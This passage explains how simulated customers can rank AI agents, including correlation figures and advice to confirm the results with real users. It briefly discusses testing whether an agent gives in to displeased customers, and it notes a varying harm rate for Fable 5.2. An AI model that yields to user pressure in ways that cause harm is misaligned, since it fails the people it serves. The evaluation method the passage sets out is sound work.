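Unlike a person, a simulated customer can begin the same conversation 100 times without remembering the earlier attempts, and an evaluator can change one of the customer's traits while keeping everything else the same. Simulators can also rank agents usefully even when the absolute scores they produce are wrong. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues had six simulators rank nine agents and compared the results with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The best simulator's rank correlation was 0.67, so if there were no ties, it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. The simulator with the highest overall quality score got 26 pairs right. Rankings this accurate are good enough to pick out promising agents, but not to choose between two that are close.

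Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. The evaluator should report whether the ranking and the main conclusions hold. A better prompt may not replace this check. A prompt based on their own findings made some of the simulator's habits more human but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

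For feedback effects, the most important thing to check is whether the simulator reproduces the reaction that drives the loop. If the concern is that an agent gives in to displeased customers, the evaluator could measure how often real customers object and set the simulator to match. Two more versions of the test could use a customer who never objects and one who objects more often than real customers. If the harm rate is about the same in all three, small errors in the simulator hardly matter for that conclusion. If it varies as much as Fable 5.2's did, the result depends on how often real customers object, and the evaluator needs good data from people.
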